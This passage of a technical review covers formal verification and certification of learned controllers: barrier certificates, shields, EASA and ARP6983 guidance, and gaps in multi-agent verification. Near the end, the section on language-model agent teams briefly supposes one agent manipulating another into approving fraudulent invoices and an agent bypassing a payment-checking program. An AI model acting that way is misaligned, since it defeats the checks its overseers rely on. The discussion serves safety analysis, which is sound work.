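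They compared this with dReal, a solver for non-linear constraints, on systems with two to four state variables. Their method verified all six barriers completely:

| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | Timed out |
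| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | Not applicable |

The slowest proof was for one of the smaller networks, so network size is not the only obstacle. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten divisions per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells, and the 16 variables of two of Qin and colleagues' drones would give 10¹⁶. Splitting only where necessary reduces the number of cells, but the growth is still exponential.

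*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for checking barriers built from ReLU networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes verification part of training by computing the training loss over whole sets of states instead of single points. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extend learned certificates to systems of several connected parts.

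| Work | What the theorem says | What is known about the trained barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | The team is safe if every robot meets its conditions | Trained on samples; some drones still got too close in tests |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | The team is safe if a graph barrier meets its conditions | Trained on samples; success rates from simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues, *GCBF+* | One valid graph barrier covers teams of any size | A candidate, with hardware tests on drones |
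| Vertovec and colleagues | A barrier that passes the check is valid | Proved over the whole modelled state space, for single systems with two to four variables |

Pairwise barriers might narrow the gap between these results. For two acceleration-controlled robots on a flat floor, relative position and velocity take only four variables to describe. But verifying each pair would not prove that a robot with five neighbours has a single control that satisfies all five constraints.

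A valid barrier also shows only that a safe control exists, not that the policy will output it. A filter that solves the optimisation problem at every step would output a safe control. In the work of Qin and colleagues and of Zhang, Garg and Fan, a second network outputs the robots' actions instead, and that network would need its own proof. Zhang, Garg and Fan consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify formally that their learned networks always keep the system safe.

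### Thousands of robots or a proof?

The discrete methods have handled far fewer agents. Garg and colleagues report that dividing a grid world into regions let shields scale from two agents to four, and Brorholt and colleagues shielded nine cars. But a discrete shield covers every run its model allows, while the results for 1,024 or 4,096 robots are averages over a limited number of tests. Zhang, Garg and Fan ran 16 random layouts for each of three trained policies. Even if all 48 runs had been collision-free, the true chance of a collision in a run could still have been as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

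The equal-shares rule shows that safety proofs are possible for large teams if their dynamics are simple enough. A warehouse robot that drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 25 centimetres. For a fleet of such robots, a handcrafted barrier with a margin slightly larger than this stopping distance may provide better assurance than a learned barrier that performed well with a thousand drones.

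## Has any of this been accepted for safety-critical use?

An aircraft manufacturer that wants to install a learned controller needs approval from a regulator, which in Europe is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). As of October 2026, neither EASA nor the bodies that write aviation standards had finished any rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Roads, railways and power grids have their own regulators, so this applies only to aviation.

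### How far the aviation guidance goes

Aviation standards require more development effort when a failure could do more harm. Development assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Air traffic systems have similar scales, where 1 is the most critical level.

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. For supervised learning, EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, partly because there was no agreed way yet to show that such a component meets the hardest objectives.

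The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Committee slides on its seventh draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the same limit of level C for aircraft. The first issue covers only networks that are trained offline by supervised learning and don't change in service. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue.

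For air traffic systems, the draft allows learned components up to level 2 on the software assurance scale, which EASA's 2024 guidance excluded.

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Left to a later issue |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Included |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending | To be added later |
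| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Excluded |
| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning and ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | The report's subject |

The standard's target date had been June 2026. The new date and the date for the separate report come from the page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. EASA (2026) announced guidance on reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems when it released the proposed third issue of its concept paper. The concept paper is not a regulation, however, and the proposed regulations cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that a second proposal will apply these regulations to individual areas of aviation.

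These limits depend on how a network learned rather than on what it does. The ACAS Xu networks learned by imitating a lookup table, so their training method would fit the first issue of the standard if their function needed no more than level C. A network with the same weights that had learned by trial and error would not fit.

A developer might try to get around this by training a policy with reinforcement learning and then training a second network to imitate it, much as VIPER does with decision trees. The second network would learn from labelled examples. But EASA also expects developers to show that their training data are correct and representative, and the labels would come from a policy that the standard doesn't cover.

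None of this bans reinforcement learning. EASA wrote that it may apply its guidance to individual certification projects before general rules exist, but warned that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. A manufacturer with a reinforcement learner could still negotiate its own certification project, but it would have much less settled guidance to work from.

### Who can override the controller?

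EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system gives advice, and a person decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3A, the system has full authority and a person monitors it remotely. At Level 3B, nobody is involved. The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and the proposed third issue adds Level 3.

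A shield lets a program override the controller, which is hard to combine with a human override. The proof for a shield assumes that every action passes through it. If a pilot switches the shielded controller off, flies into a state outside the winning set, and switches it back on, the shield may have no safe action left, even though the proof is correct. An engineer would have to restrict when the controller can resume, or prove that the controller can recover from any state a pilot might leave it in.

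On a plain reading, EASA's 2024 guidance does not let engineers develop a network to a lower assurance level, even if a shield guards against its failures. The guidance prohibits reducing the level of any item inside an "AI/ML constituent", the group of components that contains the network. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent component guards against its failures. A shield looks well suited to this approach because engineers could develop the small shield to a strict level and the large network to a lower one. EASA said it would revisit its limit as it gained experience.

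The proposed third issue may be more favourable. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post that summarises the issue's opening chapters, describes a possible reduction by one assurance level for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall. It also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that could stand in for a watchful human at Level 3. If EASA allows such a system, a verified shield would be an obvious candidate. However, a blog post is weak evidence of a regulator's wording, and the third issue is still only a proposal.

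### Formal methods on an industrial network

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on an industrial neural network in a project called ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

The project used formal methods and supporting statistics to examine whether the estimate stays stable when the inputs change slightly, whether it is robust, and whether it behaves as intended. As an invented example, a requirement could be that a 1% change in a vibration reading never changes the predicted life by more than 20 hours. A verifier can determine whether this holds by bounding the network's outputs, as in step-wise verification of a policy. But an estimator takes no actions, so the project didn't involve verifying a closed loop or keeping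 a learning agent safe.

EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help meet several of the concept paper's objectives. Collins Aerospace (2023) said the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning a way of meeting an objective that EASA would expect to accept. This is progress, because a proof has little practical value to a manufacturer if the regulator won't count it as evidence. However, the partners recommended no particular tool and named scalability as the main unsolved problem.

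EASA built on these results in a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, which it launched in 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. The three test cases were transcription of air traffic radio, visual inspection for maintenance, and collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu. The last is the closest to safe reinforcement learning because ACAS Xu is a controller. The project studied how well the data represent real conditions, how well performance carries over to new inputs, and how robust the models are. EASA is using the findings in its rulemaking and its work on the joint standard, but the project was research and did not approve any aircraft system.

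### Learned agents in air traffic

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK air traffic provider NATS and the University of Exeter have trained a reinforcement learning agent to manage aircraft, as described in their case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. They trained it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the London Area Control Centre built with data from more than 20 million flights.

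The data make this test much more realistic than a grid world, but the aircraft are simulated, so a bad instruction endangers nobody and no human controller has to override it. The assurance goal of the case study is explainability rather than a proof that aircraft stay apart. An explanation can help a controller notice a bad instruction, but it does not prevent the system from giving one.

Cockpit projects tend to leave the decision with the pilot. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a 2026 EASA competition, helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which resembles the advisory role of Level 1. Because the pilot is the main safeguard, such a system needs less proof than a controller that acts alone, but a pilot who comes to trust its advice may stop checking it.

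Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists several possible applications of AI that involve many aircraft: conflict detection in air traffic management, detect-and-avoid systems for drones, and conflict management in U-space, the European system for drone traffic. Being listed does not mean they are approved, and they don't necessarily involve several learning agents, since a single service could direct every drone.

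EASA (2026) named no approved learned controller, for one aircraft or for several, in a September overview for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The overview is not a register of approvals, so this is only weak evidence that none has been approved.

Decentralised teams would also complicate how certification divides responsibility. The draft standard treats a bounded set of machine-learning models as one unit for assurance, which could cover several networks on one drone. But assume-guarantee reasoning links agents that may belong to different companies. If drone 1 is safe only as long as drone 2 gives way, drone 1's safety case depends on drone 2's manufacturer maintaining that behaviour, including after software updates. A regulator could make the behaviour a rule for every drone in the airspace. Such a rule is also easier to check than a guarantee that applies only between two particular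 designs.

### From a proof to an approval

A proof shows that a model meets a specification. Before approving a specific system for a specific use, a regulator also considers the sensors, crew, maintenance and whatever else could go wrong.

One obstacle is traceability. In conventional aviation software, engineers break system requirements down into requirements for each part, and can link every piece of source code to one of these. They cannot identify which of a network's weights implement a requirement such as "never turn towards the intruder". In its September 2026 overview, EASA acknowledged that breaking down requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

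Formal verification can repair part of this. A proof connects a requirement directly to the network's behaviour, although it does not show which weights are responsible. Shields are easier to trace to a requirement because engineers compute them from a written property. When a shield blocks an action, an investigator can name the property the action would have put at risk. Both methods work only for requirements written as formulas. A requirement such as "fly smoothly enough that passengers are comfortable" would still need other evidence.

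Certification also covers failures. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that engineers examine how new software responds to broken equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensors before an aircraft flies with it. Proofs about learned agents often assume that these problems don't occur. For instance, a contract-based shield might permit the wrong actions if a failed sensor reported an open door as closed. Engineers can add sensor failures to the model, but this makes the model larger and the shield more restrictive.

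Then someone has to show that the model fits the real world. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the learned component has to handle. Every assumption in the proof has to hold throughout this domain. If the domain includes wet roads, an engineer would have to prove the car's braking barrier again with a lower figure for the brakes, or exclude wet roads and add a sensor that detects them. Either way, the evidence for the figure comes from brake tests, because a verifier can't supply it.

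### The cost of retraining

The joint committee's slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not. On this view, a retrained network is a new piece of software and needs new evidence. How much of the old proof survives depends on what it was about:

| What was proved | After retraining one agent | After correcting the environment model |
|---|---|---|
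| One network's outputs on a set of inputs | Repeat for that network | Still holds, though the inputs or the property may need changing |
| The whole team's behaviour over time | Repeat for the whole team | Repeat |
| A shield that stays on | Still holds | Recompute the shield |
| A guarantee for each agent, which its network meets without a shield | Check only the retrained network | Recompute the guarantees, then check every network |

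The computing time is often manageable. Verifying one agent in Particle World, or one property of the four-machine factory team, took about two hours, and a company that retrains once a month could easily repeat either. But these were small problems. Even with an automatic proof, the engineers would still have to test how well the new network performs, check that it fits the rest of the system, and update the safety assessment. EASA's overview also lists configuration control, change management and monitoring in service as parts of assurance.

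Retraining is harder when a team's guarantee covers the joint policy. If ten companies each update one agent once a month, at different times, the team needs ten new proofs a month. For each proof, all ten companies would have to share their neural networks or let a trusted party examine them. With separate guarantees, each company could check its own update privately.

Shields do best in the table, and their supporters could reasonably argue that an agent should be allowed to keep learning in service as long as its shield stays fixed. But the draft standard excludes all learning in service, even with a fixed shield.

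The exclusion prevents some useful adaptation, but with good reason, because a shield guarantees only the properties built into it, and a network that keeps changing could get worse at everything else. An air traffic agent might keep every aircraft safely apart but learn to send them on such long detours that one runs short of fuel. An engineer who foresaw this could add fuel reserves to the shield, but someone would still have to look for unforeseen problems after each update.

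## Is multi-agent learning still among the least studied settings?

In 2021, El Mqirmi and colleagues wrote that settings with several learning agents were "comparatively less explored and understood". They wrote this in their introduction, after six citations to work on formal verification and safe reinforcement learning, but did not count the studies.

Their comparison with earlier work clarifies what they meant. It covers four methods: the original shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, Mason's assured reinforcement learning, a method that verifies a learned policy and then repairs it, and a shield for PCTL constraints. Only the PCTL shield was designed for an environment with several agents, and it controls just one of them.

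Four methods are a small sample, and El Mqirmi and colleagues chose them because they resembled their own. Other groups had already begun working on multi-agent systems. In 2020, Neary and colleagues split a team's reward machine among its members, and Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio verified teams of neural agents over a limited number of steps. Still, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues described their 2021 shields as the first safety guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so El Mqirmi and colleagues were not the only group with the impression that the area was little studied.

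### What the surveys count

Five later overviews allow a rough check. The count below treats an entry as multi-agent if its method or task involves at least two agents whose policies are trained or verified, so a single learner among scripted opponents does not count. An entry is a row in the overview's main table or, for the tutorial, which has no such table, a reference.

| Overview | What the entries are | Entries | Multi-agent |
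|---|---|---|---|
| Landers and Doryab, 2023 | Tasks for testing verification methods | 24 | 1 |
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Families of methods for robot teams | 4 | 4, by design |
| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025 | Methods for safe learning | 12 | 5 |
| Marzari and colleagues, 2026 | Verification methods and tools | 17 | Not recorded |
| Goodall and colleagues, 2026 | References in a tutorial | 10 | 0 |

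The only multi-agent task Landers and Doryab list is a platoon of cars, which a single central controller could also drive. They call multi-agent verification "an under-explored research area" and cite one paper on it, by El Mqirmi and colleagues. This is weaker support for the 2021 judgement than it seems, because their search missed some existing research. Their reference list omits the work of Akintunde and colleagues, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, and the York group, all of which had appeared by 2021.

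Landers and Doryab also suspected that many single-agent techniques would extend naturally to teams. Checking a trained policy by building its Markov chain needed little change, but shields needed new ideas before agents could use them without a central controller.

Garg and colleagues describe their survey as the first on robot teams with an explicit focus on safety. Of the nine surveys they cite on multi-agent reinforcement learning or single-agent safety, only two cover both subjects.

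Among general surveys, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) has the highest share of multi-agent work, at 5 of 12 rows. But it was designed to cover both single-agent and multi-agent learning, and the five rows come from four papers, because the shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues appear twice. Of those four papers, only the one on shields starts from a formal specification. One of the others extends constrained policy optimisation to teams, and so limits an expected cost. Counting all safe multi-agent learning therefore makes the part that uses formal methods look better studied than it is.

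Marzari and colleagues classify methods by the kind of guarantee, the number of steps and the type of network, among other things, but not by the number of agents. They label none of the 17 rows in their table as a method for teams. However, they discuss teams at length in their section on open challenges, as one of the two settings that most clearly expose the limits of current methods.

The tutorial by Goodall and colleagues doesn't cover multi-agent settings, although they gave it at a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The topic probably didn't fit into an introduction. Two of the three presenters had co-written the work on contract-based shields, so they knew the subject.

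### Has the gap closed since 2021?

Much work since 2021 counts against the old judgement that multi-agent learning is among the least studied settings. That year, the experiments by El Mqirmi and colleagues included one task with three agents. Researchers have since shielded a platoon of nine cars without a central shield, checked trained teams with a model checker, and verified teams with memory against LTL formulas, though only for a few steps. In 2026 alone, separate groups published certified contracts between agents, local shields for robots that see very little, and contracts for teams with different abilities.

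All this shows that multi-agent work has grown. But the 2021 claim compared it with other settings, and single-agent work has grown too, including work on robust shields and faster verifiers. The tables above don't show which grew faster, because the surveys had different purposes and none of the tables counts papers by year. A fair test would compare the multi-agent share of all papers on formal methods for reinforcement learning in, say, 2020 and 2025.

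The answer also depends on what one wants to prove. The 2021 paper was about keeping agents safe while they learn, and several groups now have working methods for doing this with teams. Verifying teams' networks after training still seems "less explored", because the tools mostly handle one network at a time and the main experiments with teams cover few agents, few steps or very small models.

### Compared with other gaps

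Marzari and colleagues name several other weak points, and their table gives a rough idea of how weak each one is. Of the 17 entries, three deal with more than one step, two can handle recurrent policies, and one covers transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They mark the transformer entry as not ready for reinforcement learning.

Transformers are hard to verify for two reasons. Many verifiers rely on the network being piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but a transformer's attention and softmax operations are not piecewise linear. A transformer's input is also a history of variable length, so a verifier cannot just bound a fixed list of inputs.

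Unknown dynamics have received more attention. Robust shields already allow for uncertain probabilities, and the last part of Goodall and colleagues' tutorial covers agents that start without a usable safety model. One approach fits a statistical model of the dynamics and allows an action only if a backup policy could still bring the system back to a safe set. Another trains a neural model of the environment and uses it to simulate many continuations. If too few satisfy the safety formula, the backup policy acts instead. Goodall and colleagues present both for cases where the final policy doesn't need to be provably safe, so they only partly solve the problem.

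Existing methods handle rare events over long runs even less well. According to Marzari and colleagues, worst-case methods either miss such failures or overestimate them too much. An engineer needs about three million test runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a million runs.

Tentatively ordered from least to best covered, the settings are transformer policies, rare events, the verification of trained teams, recurrent policies, and unknown dynamics. The first and last places seem fairly safe, but the middle could easily change with a different choice of papers, partly because the categories overlap. Agents that act on their own observations usually need memory, so Marzari and colleagues define verification for teams in terms of recurrent policies. Rare events are also more likely in a team. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if each pair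 has an independent one-in-a-million chance of colliding during a run, the chance of at least one collision is about 45 in a million.

For this reason, listing "multi-agent" as a separate gap is somewhat misleading. Verifying a real team of agents usually means dealing with most of the other gaps too.

### The thinnest cases within multi-agent work

Most work assumes that the agents share a goal, as Kushwaha and colleagues say of safe multi-agent learning in general. El Mqirmi and colleagues consider only cooperative teams, as do Marzari and colleagues in their formal definition. Garg and colleagues leave multi-agent games out of their survey. Exceptions include the game-solving methods for neuro-symbolic systems and a method in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues in which one car plans for how another will respond.

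When agents have separate goals, it is less clear what counts as a safe solution. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can earn more without breaking its own safety limit, given what the others do. Suppose two robots from different companies share a doorway. A robot earns 10 if it goes through alone and nothing otherwise, and each company must keep the collision probability at or below 1%. If each robot independently enters 10% of the time, they collide 1% of the time. Neither can enter more often without breaking its limit, so this is a constrained equilibrium, and each robot earns 0.9 on average.

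In another equilibrium, robot 1 always enters and robot 2 enters 1% of the time. Robot 1 then earns 9.9 and robot 2 earns nothing. Neither equilibrium is preferable under the definition, and the companies are unlikely to agree on one by themselves. Neither company fully controls whether it complies, either. If robot 2 goes from entering 10% of the time to 20%, robot 1 exceeds its own limit even though its behavior hasn't changed. Kushwaha and colleagues say that algorithms for finding such equilibria are not well developed.

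Teams whose members come and go have received even less attention. Kushwaha and colleagues list them as an open problem and give the example of a factory that adds and removes robots. In the platoon studied by Brorholt and colleagues, every gap must stay below 200 metres. If a car leaves the road when the gaps in front of it and behind it are both 120 metres, the new gap is at least 240 metres, which immediately violates the requirement even though every shield worked correctly. The graph barrier theorem does cover teams of any size, but only with a valid barrier.

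Unreliable communication falls between two common assumptions, that agents exchange messages instantly or that they exchange none. If two warehouse robots approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second and their position messages arrive half a second late, they are 1 metre closer than those messages indicate. An engineer can enlarge the safety margin if the delay has a known upper limit, but a lost message has no such limit. Garg and colleagues point out that surveys of single-agent safety leave out this kind of disturbance, and they devote part of their own survey to it.

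Some work addresses limited communication. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a method in which each agent considers only the agents within a few links of it in the communication network. With a limit of two links, a robot in the middle of a long line would consider four others. The method constrains expected costs, though, so its guarantee is of a different kind from a shield's.

Human participants may be the least studied case of all. In the methods that Kushwaha and colleagues review, a human oversees training and cancels dangerous actions. A nurse who works among delivery robots is instead a participant, but she has no policy network for a verification tool to query, and a shield cannot block her actions.

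Engineers can still treat a person as part of the environment and guard against everything the person might do. For example, the front car in the platoon, which the environment controls, could have a human driver. This works reasonably well on a road because cars can only brake and accelerate so fast. In a hospital corridor, where someone may step out of any door, it could keep the robots from moving at all. To guard against fewer possibilities, engineers would need a model of how people behave.

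### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions, such as sending an email or running a command. Several can work as a team by exchanging messages. Landers and Doryab, Kushwaha and colleagues, and Marzari and colleagues do not list such teams among their open problems, though the remarks on transformers come closest.

The methods developed for other agents suggest two very different guarantees. An engineer can check the agents' actions against rules, or try to prove properties of the networks that choose those actions.

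Suppose agent 1 prepares invoices, agent 2 approves them and agent 3 pays them. The rule is that nobody pays an invoice before agent 2 has approved it. A small program between the agents and the payment system can keep a list of approved invoices and refuse all other payments. This is a simple shield, and it works however large the language models are. It is even easier to build than a shield for a car, because refusing a payment never breaks the rule and so there is no winning set to compute.

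The guarantee covers only the order of the actions. If a message from agent 1 leads agent 2 to approve every invoice, including fraudulent ones, every payment still follows the rule. The guarantee fails if an agent finds a way to pay that bypasses the program. A requirement such as "do not reveal confidential information" is much harder to check, because someone must first define which texts reveal it.

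A proof about the network would have to show, for example, that agent 2 never approves an invoice above a certain amount, whatever messages it receives. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token messages. A model typically evaluates its network once for each token it writes, so a 200-token reply takes 200 evaluations, each of which depends on the ones before. Then the next agent reads the reply and the process starts again.

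No entry in the table by Marzari and colleagues is close to this. For now, anyone who hears that a team of language-model agents has been "formally verified" should assume the claim concerns rules on actions, and ask which actions the checking program can detect.

### Why the tools lag behind

The lag comes partly from the growth in joint actions and from teammates that keep changing, but also from the verification tools. The best verifiers take one network and one property. In VNN-LIB, a common format for their queries, an engineer writes constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The format has no separate place for a second agent or the environment.

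For a single decision, the engineer can get around this by treating two robots' networks as one larger network and asking whether both can choose "enter" at once. Checking a sequence of decisions is more computationally demanding. Landers and Doryab explain that verifying t decisions in a row by a network with n units amounts to verifying one network with t × n units. For three agents with 300 units each, ten decisions come to 9,000 units, not counting the environment.

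Developers of verifiers also lack a common benchmark for multi-agent learning. The annual competition ranks their tools on thousands of queries, but these concern single networks. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmark, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements. Kushwaha and colleagues list three sets of simulated multi-robot tasks for safe learning. Researchers can use these to count violations, but a tool like Storm cannot check a simulator.

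Without shared tasks, results are hard to compare. Adalat et al. and Brorholt et al. both shield platoons, but the published figures don't show which method would do better on the same road. A useful benchmark would need a simulator for training, a matching formal model and a fixed list of requirements. It should also come in sizes from two agents upwards, to show how many agents each method can handle.

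Researchers working on these problems come from different communities. Goodall and colleagues use labelled MDPs and temporal logic, Kushwaha and colleagues use limits on expected cost, and Garg and colleagues write equations of motion. Even basic terms vary. Garg and colleagues call a team "decentralised" if its members do not communicate and "distributed" if they do, but warn that other authors use the two words interchangeably.

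In 2025, Kushwaha and colleagues wrote that a comprehensive survey of safe multi-agent reinforcement learning was still lacking. Their related-work section does not mention a long survey of the topic, focused on robot teams, that Garg and colleagues had published two years earlier.
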